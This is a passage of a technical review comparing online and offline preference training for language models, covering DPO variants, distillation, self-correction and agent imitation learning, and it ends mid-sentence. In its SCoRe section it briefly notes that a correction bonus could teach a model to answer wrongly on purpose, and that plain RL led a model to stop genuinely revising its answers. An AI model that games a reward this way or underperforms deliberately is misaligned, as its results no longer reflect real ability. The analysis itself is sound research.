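Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both offline and online training, with models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters that summarized forum posts in at most 53 tokens. The offline run trained on about 93,000 comparisons. For the online run, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and adding only one output layer. The SFT policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Both runs used the same settings and number of training steps.

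The run with new summaries won clearly, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds. In a separate test with different amounts of preference data, the win rates differed by a fairly constant 10 to 12 percentage points. Each win rate comes from 600 posts, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Swamy and colleagues call this run online, but the SFT policy wrote all the summaries before training began. The data were on-policy at step zero and became stale as training went on, as in the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues originally outlined for DPO. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require training on the new mistakes a policy makes as it changes. The main differences from ordinary offline training were that the summaries came from the starting policy and that each pair contrasted the best and worst of 25 attempts.

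A variation on the experiment suggests that where the summaries came from mattered. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs that the SFT policy had written and GPT-4o had labelled. Ordinary DPO on these pairs now did about as well as DPO on summaries that the same policy had written and the reward model had ranked.

They then sampled new summaries from the DPO-trained policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained again. The policy improved further without any new labels from GPT-4o. Extra training could explain some of that gain, but in the main experiment, a round of fresh samples had helped more than a second pass over the offline pairs.

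Adding more samples did not have the same effect. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run barely changed the win rate.

### Judging as the easier skill

Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference between online and offline training to a "generation-verification gap" rather than to the sampling itself. By this they mean that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In their account, reinforcement learning, or DPO on samples ranked by the learned judge, then uses those judgments to train a better writer.

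Several results fit this account. A reward model predicted preferences on held-out comparisons better than a policy that served as its own judge, and it was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy that wrote the summaries picked about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large model.

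If this account is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, so there was little planning to learn. Online training added about 1 percentage point at best. This result is consistent with the prediction, but equally consistent with the idea that fresh samples help a policy handle its own prefixes, because an early mistake in a response of at most five tokens has almost no later text to affect.

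The other test used summaries of normal length and scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the summary being scored. Judging a summary this way requires the reference, and a model that can produce the reference can give it as its summary. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass over the offline data raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

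This is better evidence for their account, because the policy trained on its own full-length text and gained nothing. Fresh samples are not enough if the judge can't rank them accurately. The result is consistent with the claim about rollout-dependent errors, but it refutes the simpler idea that online training works because the policy trains on its own text.

### How much a reward model adds without sampling

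If much of the benefit comes from the reward model, offline training should be able to capture some of it. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained a large reward model and used it both to relabel the data and for the final evaluation. They compared ordinary DPO with iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses before each of three rounds and a smaller reward model picks the best and worst of every eight.

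Their own method, DP3O, uses the smaller reward model but no new responses. It trains on the original pairs and replaces each firm label with a mixture of that label and the reward model's estimated probability. If the reward model gives the preferred response a 60% chance of being better, and the label and the estimate have equal weight, the target is 80%. DPO would keep raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's without limit, while DP3O stops when the policy's implied preference reaches 80%.

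The results for policies with 2.8 billion parameters show how much this helps. Each win rate averages two comparisons, one against the starting model's responses and one against the dataset's preferred responses. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with some labels flipped at random.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
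| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The paper's abstract calls DP3O and iterative DPO "comparable", which somewhat overstates the result because they were still almost 5 points apart. In a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, DP3O came close to iterative DPO in about half the computing time.

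DP3O trains on the same responses as DPO, so its gain can't come from a direct training signal at any new prefix. Softer labels alone don't explain the gain either, because two methods that soften every label by a fixed amount did worse than DPO, with 54.7% and 58.3%. The reward model's estimates seem to contain useful information about which comparisons were close.

Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why a separate reward model learns preferences better. When they trained on randomly flipped labels, a policy used to judge its own responses could memorize the labels completely, while a reward model built on the same network stayed at chance. A policy can adjust the probability of every token, whereas a reward model can adjust only one score per response, so a policy can more easily fit the training pairs without learning the preferences behind them.

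They criticize earlier studies, including that of Tang and colleagues, for overlooking the quality of the reward model. This is not quite fair to Tang and colleagues, who did measure it. On text from the online run, their small judge was generally more accurate than the policies that served as their own judges, as the claim about rollout-dependent errors requires. This advantage weakened during training, and the judge's accuracy fell as the online policy drifted away from the data the judge had trained on.

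Fresh sampling may explain the remaining half of the gap, though iterative DPO also benefits from choosing the best and worst of eight responses. Zhang and colleagues say it is "likely part of the story" that the model learns from its own responses and so gradually corrects its mistakes.

The experiments with flipped labels show the danger of relying on the judge. When 45% of the labels were wrong, DPO and DP3O still improved slightly on the starting model, but iterative DPO got worse with every round and by the end beat the starting model in only 17% of comparisons. Each round produced new text that the faulty judge could mislabel, and the policy trained on those labels as if they were certain. DP3O was less vulnerable because an unsure judge gives probabilities near 50%, which provide only a weak training signal.

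### When a model's own text is poor training data

Fresh samples from the model can also be the wrong training data, even when the judge is consistent. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* used one preference model to label every pair, then trained several models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the responses came either from a public dataset or from the model itself just before the round began. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

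| Gain in percentage points | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one, dataset's responses | 3.14 | 12.65 | 0.16 |
| Round one, own responses | 9.45 | 5.58 | −1.60 |
| Round two after dataset round, dataset's responses | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.47 |
| Round two after dataset round, own responses | 12.84 | 12.51 | −1.05 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset's, but Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the dataset's. Phi-2 became slightly worse, although a change of one or two points could be noise. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with the dataset's responses in both rounds.

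Zephyr had earlier learned little from its own responses, but this changed in the second round. After one round on the dataset, it gained 12.51 points from training on its own responses and only 3.00 from more training on the dataset.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* explains this with two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and a stronger one then benefits more from high-quality responses. To tell which stage a model has reached, the judge compares the model's responses with those in the dataset. Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After its round on the dataset, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. (The paper's formula for this score has the two sides reversed, but its algorithm and its reading of the results agree with this description.)

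The rule of thumb is to train on either the dataset's responses or the model's own, whichever win more comparisons, and it predicts most of the results. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but further training on them gained only 5.46 points, while training on the dataset's responses gained 8.52.

This pattern fits the coverage problem that online learning faces at the start, since Phi-2's own pairs contained few examples of what it should have written. Mistakes on self-generated prefixes are probably not the main problem for such a model, which would explain why outside text helps more.

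For a model that has passed this stage, the results seem to support training on self-generated text, although part of the benefit came from the quality of the text, regardless of who wrote it. In another second round, Zephyr gained 8.55 points from training on Llama-3's responses, compared with 3.00 from the dataset and 12.51 from its own responses. Llama-3's better responses therefore produced more than half of the apparent advantage that Zephyr's own text had over the dataset. Without the correction for length, Zephyr's own text and Llama-3's led to nearly equal win rates, 36.9% and 37.0%.

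### How fresh the samples have to be

These results are relevant to semi-online training. Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so developers have reason to ask how stale the data can become. The light shuffling by Tang and colleagues is the clearest evidence because it changed only the timing of the data. A policy could evidently learn from batches that were slightly out of order without losing quality.

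Shuffled batches contain text from both earlier and later versions of the policy, whereas real semi-online training uses only text from earlier versions. The experiment with pairs from the finished online policy suggests that training on text from a much better future version may be especially unhelpful. If so, results from shuffled batches overstate the harm of training on old data.

Studies with a few rounds of sampling had similar results. Swamy and colleagues found a large gain from a single batch sampled before training, and a further gain from a second batch sampled from the updated policy. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Llama-3's score rose from 24.6% to 34.0% after one round of training on its own responses and to 44.5% after a second. Using the dataset for the second round instead would have added only 2.3 points.

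In Zhang and colleagues' clean-label experiment, each round of iterative DPO used fresh samples for a third of the prompts. Iterative DPO reached 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three. Ordinary DPO, trained on all the prompts at once, reached 63.3%, so iterative DPO scored higher only after the third round.

None of these studies trained for another round on the previous round's samples, so it is unclear how much of each later gain came from fresh data and how much from more training. Still, a few well-timed batches can probably provide much of the benefit of sampling at every step. A study can also call its method "online" while giving the policy only one or two chances to learn from its current mistakes.

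### Several ways to reach the same win rate

These win rates all come from responses that the trained policies wrote themselves, so they reflect performance on self-generated prefixes. By this measure, offline training clearly improves a model's own text, though it may leave some errors uncorrected. In the clean-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, ordinary DPO beat its starting model in 78.6% of comparisons.

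But a win rate combines how often the policy makes a mistake, what it does after a mistake, and how good its responses are when it makes none. In the invented example below, three online policies have the same overall advantage over an offline one.

| Policy (invented data) | Responses with a slip | Bad after a slip | Bad without a slip | Bad overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 20% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
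| Online, fewer slips | 10% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| Online, better recovery | 20% | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Online, better in other ways | 20% | 90% | 22.5% | 36% |

Only the policy that recovers better has learned something it could not have learned directly from the offline data. The policy that makes fewer slips might have learned to avoid them at ordinary prefixes, which preference pairs can cover. The last policy might have learned to choose more relevant details or to write in a style that the judge prefers.

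In the summarization experiments, recovery from the model's own errors probably explains little of the gap between online and offline training, because the summaries are short and a judge scores the whole text. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training has a larger advantage in tasks that require longer planning, such as agent tasks, but they did not test any.

The shuffling experiment comes closest to supporting the strong reading, since it shows that a policy can benefit from data that match its current behaviour. But the benefit might come from avoiding displacement rather than from learning to recover. Running the prefix-swap test on both policies would distinguish these two explanations.

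## Experiments that change who wrote the prefix

A more direct test than comparing win rates is to change who wrote the prefixes the model learns to continue, while keeping the source of the corrections the same. Most experiments of this kind train a model to imitate corrected answers or a stronger model, and do not use preference pairs. They still test the claim, because it depends on which prefixes the model trains on, and imitating fixed text, like offline preference optimization, does not train the model on the prefixes it generates itself.

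### Old mistakes and current ones

In self-correction, a model answers a problem and is then asked to fix any errors, so its first answer becomes part of the prefix for its second. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected wrong answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash had given to competition mathematics problems, paired them with correct answers to the same problems, and fine-tuned the model to write the correct answer after the wrong one. They call this method Pair-SFT.

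During training, the model was tested on correcting first answers generated either by the model as it was before training or by the model in its current state. Its correction rate on the old answers rose, with a slight rise even on problems held out of training, but its rate on its current answers fell substantially.

This is close to the prefix-swap test, and the result is what we would expect if errors are rollout-dependent. The recorded mistakes came from the same model before training, so even a model's own mistakes can become outdated as it trains. It seems unlikely that the rate fell because training left only the hardest mistakes, since the model got 52.4% of its first answers right after training and 52.6% before.

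The results of the final test, on 500 other problems, are less clear. The test includes SCoRe, an online method that Kumar and colleagues developed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Wrong first answers | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 237 | 23 | 79 | 41.4% |
| Pair-SFT | 238 | 27 | 18 | 54.2% |
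| SCoRe | 200 | 29 | 7 | 64.4% |

The instruction does not indicate whether the first answer is right, and the untrained model often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Pair-SFT raised final accuracy by almost 13 points, nearly all of it by teaching the model to keep correct answers; it fixed only four more wrong answers. SCoRe fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with 11.3% for Pair-SFT, but much of its advantage came from better first answers.

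Kumar and colleagues found a larger contrast in programming, using Gemini 1.0 Pro. After Pair-SFT, the model repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, it repaired 13 of its own 76 failures before training and 7 of 72 after Pair-SFT. The model trained with SCoRe repaired 25 of 78. However, the PaLM 2 programs came from the same family of tasks as the training data and HumanEval did not, so the two tests differ in their problems as well as in who made the mistakes.

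Fresh samples alone did not solve the problem. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, its first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model learned to give its best answer first and then barely change it. That strategy earns full reward on the training problems, so the reward does not favour learning to correct a wrong first answer.

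SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, it rewards good second answers while a KL penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, including its mistakes. In the second, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second answer's reward, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, the second answer's reward is 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if it repeats a right one, and $-2$ if it changes a right one to a wrong one.

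Such a bonus could teach a model to get its first answer wrong. That does not seem to have happened in mathematics, where first-answer accuracy rose to 60%. SCoRe's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. This gain fell to 2.6 points without the bonus. It fell to 2.2 without the first training stage, and also when the second stage used SFT on the model's successful corrections instead of reinforcement learning.

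### One teacher, two kinds of text

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher can supply these for any prefix, so researchers can keep the teacher and the loss the same and change only who wrote the prefix. After an error such as "168 × 3 = 514", a good teacher would give a high probability to words that begin a correction.

Distillation tests whether the same kind of guidance helps more when it is given on the learner's own prefixes. It differs from preference training in that it has no rejected responses, and a teacher's full next-token probabilities contain far more information than a label on a pair. A student may therefore learn from those probabilities how to recover from its own errors when it could not have learned this from comparisons.

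Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, made the source of the text an adjustable setting. If $D(x, y)$ is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities along a response $y$, they minimize

$$(1 - \lambda)\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D(x, y)\big] + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[D(x, y)\big]$$

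The student trains only on fixed text when $\lambda = 0$ and only on its own text when $\lambda = 1$. Training on the student's own text gave the best results in translation and arithmetic, and in summarization any use of it beat fixed text alone. Averaged across student sizes, distillation on student text gained 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as common methods that use fixed text. In summarization, the smallest student did better when trained on its own summaries of 5% of the articles than on the full set of human summaries.

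The student also writes new text at every step, while the fixed text stays the same, so some of the advantage may come from more varied training text. The models were also small, with students of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher that solved only 28% of the grade-school mathematics problems.

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and found almost no advantage. They trained specialist teachers by reinforcement learning, then combined the teachers' skills in one student that started from the same weights. Their four methods differ in who wrote each part of the prefix.

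| Method | Earlier turns by | Current response by | Student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher's tokens |
| Soft distillation | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher's probabilities |
| Offline-MOPD | Teacher | Student | Teacher's probabilities |
| MOPD (on-policy) | Student | Student | Teacher's probabilities |

All four methods reached nearly the same accuracy across four models and eleven benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, the 8-billion-parameter student rose from 27.1% to between 41.0% and 42.5%, depending on the method, and its best teacher scored 41.2%. The methods were also about equal on the group of tasks made up entirely of agent work, where every action changes the later prefixes. On-policy distillation took 23 times as many GPU-hours as SFT on that group and 15 times as many on the other group.

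Xie and colleagues attribute much of on-policy distillation's advantage in earlier studies to poor tuning of the offline methods. Changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and methods that use teacher text worked best at about five times the learning rate of methods that use student text. A study that uses one rate for both will therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage. When Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons with separately tuned rates, and trained SFT only on the teacher's successful attempts, the advantage shrank in all four.

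This is the strongest evidence against a general version of the strong reading. If training on fixed text always left many rollout-dependent errors, the SFT students should have fallen behind on the agent tasks, but they did not. The result fits Foster and colleagues' argument that a close enough imitator rarely leaves the expert's path. However, the setting favoured SFT because the students and their teachers started from the same weights and so probably produced similar text. DPO lacks this advantage when its training responses come from unrelated models.

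On tasks outside the training data, SFT lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.0 points in one group of experiments and 2.0 in the other. On-policy distillation lowered it by 0.8 points in the first and raised it by 0.6 in the second. Xie and colleagues call the methods similar on these tasks, but the gaps are larger than the variation between their random seeds.

Training on fixed text can also reduce measured exposure bias. The offline method in *DistillLens* (2026) reduced it significantly compared with standard distillation, without using any text generated by the student. In the paper's comparisons, on-policy methods still outperformed offline ones.

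### When the teacher can't continue the student's text

DAgger assumes an expert who can choose the right action in any state the learner reaches, but a language model acting as the teacher may not be able to. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this by cutting off students' solutions to math problems at different lengths and having the teacher finish them. When the student's solution was wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as it continued from more of the student's text.

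The teacher's guidance may be least reliable where the student most needs it. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists unreliable guidance on student prefixes as one of three failures of the usual method, which checks only the token the student sampled at each position. The paper's alternative compares several of the teacher's likely tokens at each prefix, and also changes sampling and the handling of special tokens. Together, these changes improved performance by 19.8% over the usual method.

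Even when a teacher model detects an error, little of the training may go towards correcting it. *DiffGate* (2026) measured the disagreement between a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. In mathematics, the amount of disagreement had essentially no relation to whether a solution was wrong. It was a weak predictor in programming, where a randomly chosen wrong program showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one 60% of the time. The largest disagreements were often about ordinary words or variable names, so training on them would pull the student towards the teacher's style more than towards a correction.

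*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the most capable teacher in its experiments failed to help the student. Success depended on whether the teacher's token scores separated the student's right solutions from its wrong ones. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs in which the loss stopped falling while the student still differed substantially from the teacher.

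Researchers disagree on what to do with failed attempts. *DiffGate* applies the teacher's guidance only to failed attempts, because those are where the student needs correcting. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses only the early part of a failed attempt, before the guidance deteriorates. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead improves the teacher before distillation begins, by training it to continue student prefixes of random length and rewarding each correct final answer.

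### An expert who takes over mid-task

Agents offer a harder test because a run can last dozens of turns. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the histories of expert and student agents on ten software problems. Although the students had trained on the expert's runs, their histories drifted from the expert's, and the gap grew sharply between turns 10 and 30.

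Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let the student start a task and have the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, take over at a random turn. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the history. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. They kept only runs whose final code passed its tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. Unlike in DAgger, the expert finishes the task, so running the tests checks whether its corrections worked.

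The main student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 complete expert runs. The table shows how many of 500 real software issues it solved after further training.

| Further training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert takeovers and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 expert takeovers and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

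The student gained more from the mixture with takeovers than from a larger number of complete expert runs, but the 3-point difference is only 15 issues and could be chance. Lauffer and colleagues also report a 4.6-point lead over 2,000 complete expert runs, about the same amount of data as the smaller mixture.

The student benefited from its own text only as a prefix. When training also included the turns the student wrote, the best score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, although including them made no difference at 7 billion parameters. Training on the student's own successful runs severely reduced performance. A run can pass its tests despite many poor steps, and imitation reinforces those steps too.

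It is unclear whether the takeovers taught recovery. An AI judge examined the failed runs and found that, with or without takeovers in the training data, about 18% ended without a submitted solution and about half of those were stuck in loops. If the student had learned to escape from dead ends, fewer runs should have ended that way, although the numbers are small. Later takeovers, which leave more of the student's text in the prefix, also gave only slightly better results than early ones.

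### Preference training on self-written conversations

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) varied who wrote the prefix during preference training. They used three versions of DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for conversations of up to five turns with a user simulated by a larger model. Each version compared two possible final replies, and a reward model chose the better one. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the starting model on 500 conversations.

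| DPO win rate (%) at turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history, recorded replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| Recorded history, model's own replies | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| Model's own history and replies | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

Fully offline DPO made the model slightly worse. Using the model's own final replies added almost 6 points, and using its own history added another 2. Both changes put more self-generated prefixes into the data, since every prefix inside a sampled reply is also the model's own. But changing the replies also changes their quality and style, so the effect of changing the history is easier to interpret.

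The benefit of a self-written history grew from 0.6 points at the first turn to 3.6 at the fifth, as expected if errors build up over a conversation. With 500 conversations, chance could explain any one of these gaps. REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward instead of preference labels, showed the same pattern more strongly. Its model's own history was 4.8 points worse at the first turn but 9.4 points better at the fifth.

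Part of this benefit may come from the simulated user. The models trained on their own histories were trained and tested with the same simulated user, while the recorded histories contained other users' messages. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fixed the user's questions in advance, so only the model's earlier replies differed. They did not test DPO in this experiment. REBEL's win rate rose from 70.4% to 73.4% on the same dataset when the model wrote its own history, but only from 79.6% to 80.2% on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

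Their own method, REFUEL, also trains replies in the middle of a conversation. It stops a conversation at a random turn with history $s$, samples two replies $y$ and $y'$, and continues each to the end. If the finished conversations receive rewards $R$ and $R'$, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^{2}$$

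where $\pi_t$ is the policy that generated the conversations and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. This resembles the IPO loss, except that the target is the difference in reward between the two finished conversations. A reply that exposes and fixes an earlier misunderstanding can therefore earn credit for the better turns that follow.

In conversations with the simulated user, REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.6%, rising from 55.2% at the first turn to 58.6% at the fifth. It collected conversations only before each of its two training rounds, and the second round added 0.3 points to the average. Most of its benefit therefore did not depend on sampling at every step.

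When REBEL trained replies at every turn from recorded histories, it averaged 54.2%, about 2.5 points less than REFUEL. With fixed questions on the same dataset, REBEL scored 34.4% and REFUEL scored 79.6%. REBEL had reached 70.4% by training only the last turn on recorded histories, so the lack of model-written prefixes probably doesn't fully explain the every-turn result.

Gao and colleagues' DPO experiment comes closest to testing the exact claim, but its win rates do not measure how often a model repaired its own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues counted repairs, but they trained with SFT. None of the experiments above measured errors on self-generated prefixes before and after DPO. Running the prefix-swap test on Gao and colleagues' starting model and their three DPO models would provide that measurement.

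## Offline methods that try to supply the missing prefixes

A fixed training set can still contain the model's own text if someone samples it before training begins. Several offline methods do this, and others reweight old data to imitate samples from the current policy. If these methods let a model correct its own errors, the strong reading holds only for some datasets, not for offline training in general.

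### Sampling the pairs before training

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web over many turns. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 runs, most of them by commercial models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a stronger language model scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, giving up to four pairs per task, and used the resulting set of about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

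The starting policy reached every prefix in these pairs, including the text its searches returned. A high-scoring run may contain a useless search followed by a better one, and DPO can then make that recovery more likely. Training on these pairs can therefore teach the model to recover from mistakes it was making when DPO began.

| Score (%) | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
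|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker before DPO | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, trained online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

DPO raised all six scores, by 2.2 points on average. WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of the same size, was still ahead on three benchmarks, but it was trained on different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling. The effect of online training varied widely between two other agents in the same comparison. On BrowseComp-ZH, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1 after online training, while DeepDive-9B slipped from 15.7 to 15.1.

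One argument for OffSeeker's approach is its lower cost. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent online for 50 steps, which cost about \$350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes per step. They list OffSeeker's search cost during training as zero. Generating the runs presumably required searches too, but other developers can reuse the published data without repeating them.

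The pairs cover only the mistakes of the fine-tuned model. As DPO changes how the agent searches, the agent will open different pages and reach dead ends that no pair contains. Kumar and colleagues' self-correction experiment shows the risk. Their model got better at fixing its old mistakes but worse at fixing its current ones.

### Treating the model's own answer as a bad example

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a third response to each pair. The reference model generates this response before training by always taking its most probable next token. Training then lowers the response's probability, but only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

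On AlpacaEval 2.0, this raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 46.4%, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for the best alternative tested. Gemma-2-9B reached 78.2%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 74.9% for the best alternative. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the reported settings are those that scored best on this benchmark, and Sun tested no other benchmarks.

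The method penalizes answers that nobody has judged, so if the reference model already solves the pens problem correctly, the penalty can make its correct solution less likely. Sun acknowledges that future work should establish when to penalize such answers. The condition for applying the penalty is also crude, because it compares total log-probabilities, which fall as responses get longer. A preferred response may therefore trigger the penalty just by being long.

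The method adds prefixes from one model-written path per prompt. But if that path contains 514, the penalty applies there as it would in an ordinary rejected response, and nothing in the loss favors the correction.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* analyses what happens when the preferred responses stay fixed and every rejected response is a fresh sample from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, all pairs have nearly the same weight, and the rejected responses have almost no effect on average, because

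$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The policy writes likely responses often and unlikely ones rarely, so when training pushes each response down as often as the policy writes it, the effects cancel out. The remaining update is close to SFT on the preferred responses, with a weak pull towards the reference policy. In the paper's experiments with one dataset, this version of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and plain SFT on the same preferred responses scored 35.8%. With another dataset, the scores were 19.0% for DPO and 18.7% for SFT.

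Sun's penalty avoids this cancellation because it always targets the same answer. In general, though, a model learns little about its errors from rejecting its own text indiscriminately. It needs a judge to pick out the worse responses, as Swamy and colleagues' experiments also suggest.

### New weights for old pairs

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* applies it to DPO by multiplying the loss on each pair by

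$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the reference policy wrote the data and the current policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write each of the two responses, the pair gets a weight of 4. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs written by the current policy and labeled the same way. This holds only if the reference policy can write everything that the current policy can write.

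Language models formally meet that condition, but this helps little with a finite dataset. For example, if the current policy gives a response a probability of 0.3 and the reference policy gave it 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that the response never appears in 10,000 samples from the reference policy. If it appears once, a weight of 3,000 restores its proper share of the average, but no weighting scheme can restore a response that is missing from the dataset.

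A weight of 3,000 would also let one example dominate training, so the method caps the weights. (The printed formula sets a minimum instead, but the text and the experiments describe a maximum.) The best cap in the summarization experiment was about 2.7, far too low to compensate for how rare this response is.

The weighted loss still beat DPO. With Llama-3.2-3B and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the dataset's in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for DPO. In summarization with weak regularization towards the reference policy, several other methods got worse after 30% to 40% of the training data, but the weighted loss did not.

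According to the paper, the weights shrink as the policy moves away from the data, so training gradually stops by itself. If the policy writes text that the reference policy could not have produced, the method makes no update for that text. This limits the damage from training on old data but leaves any new errors uncorrected.

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a thought experiment. The current policy writes pairs of responses, and a labeller keeps only the pairs that already appear in the dataset, where their labels can be looked up. Training on the kept pairs is equivalent to weighting each pair in the dataset by the probability that the current policy would write it. The method therefore can't train on mistakes that are absent from the dataset, because the labeller discards any pair that contains one.

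In practice, the probability of a long response is too small to use, so they take the geometric average of its token probabilities. Suppose all responses have 100 tokens, and this average is 0.8 for both responses in one pair and 0.5 for both in another. The policy would produce the first pair more than $10^{40}$ times as often, but the first pair gets only 2.6 times the weight. By default, they also adjust each token's probability for how uncertain the model is at that point, so that hard prompts don't automatically get low weights.

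*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also objects that a proper correction needs the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's. Responses that the old policy was more likely to produce are already more common in the data, so multiplying by the new policy's probability alone counts them too heavily. The paper nonetheless found that WPO consistently improved on DPO.

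Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues reweighted preference data from other models, which raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of a Mistral model from 20.6% with ordinary DPO to 24.4%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.2% to 33.8%. Adding labelled responses from the models themselves had a much larger effect, raising the ordinary DPO scores to 37.9% and 44.2%. Not all of this gain is due to the prefixes, because the new responses came with new labels, but reweighting recovered only a modest part of it. They also report that the model's own responses matter more as rejected examples than as preferred ones.

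### Pairs that split at the first wrong step

Reweighting leaves the text of each pair alone, whereas step-level methods rebuild the pairs around a particular mistake. In Step-DPO, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, both responses share a series of correct steps $s_{<k}$ and differ only in the next one. The loss is

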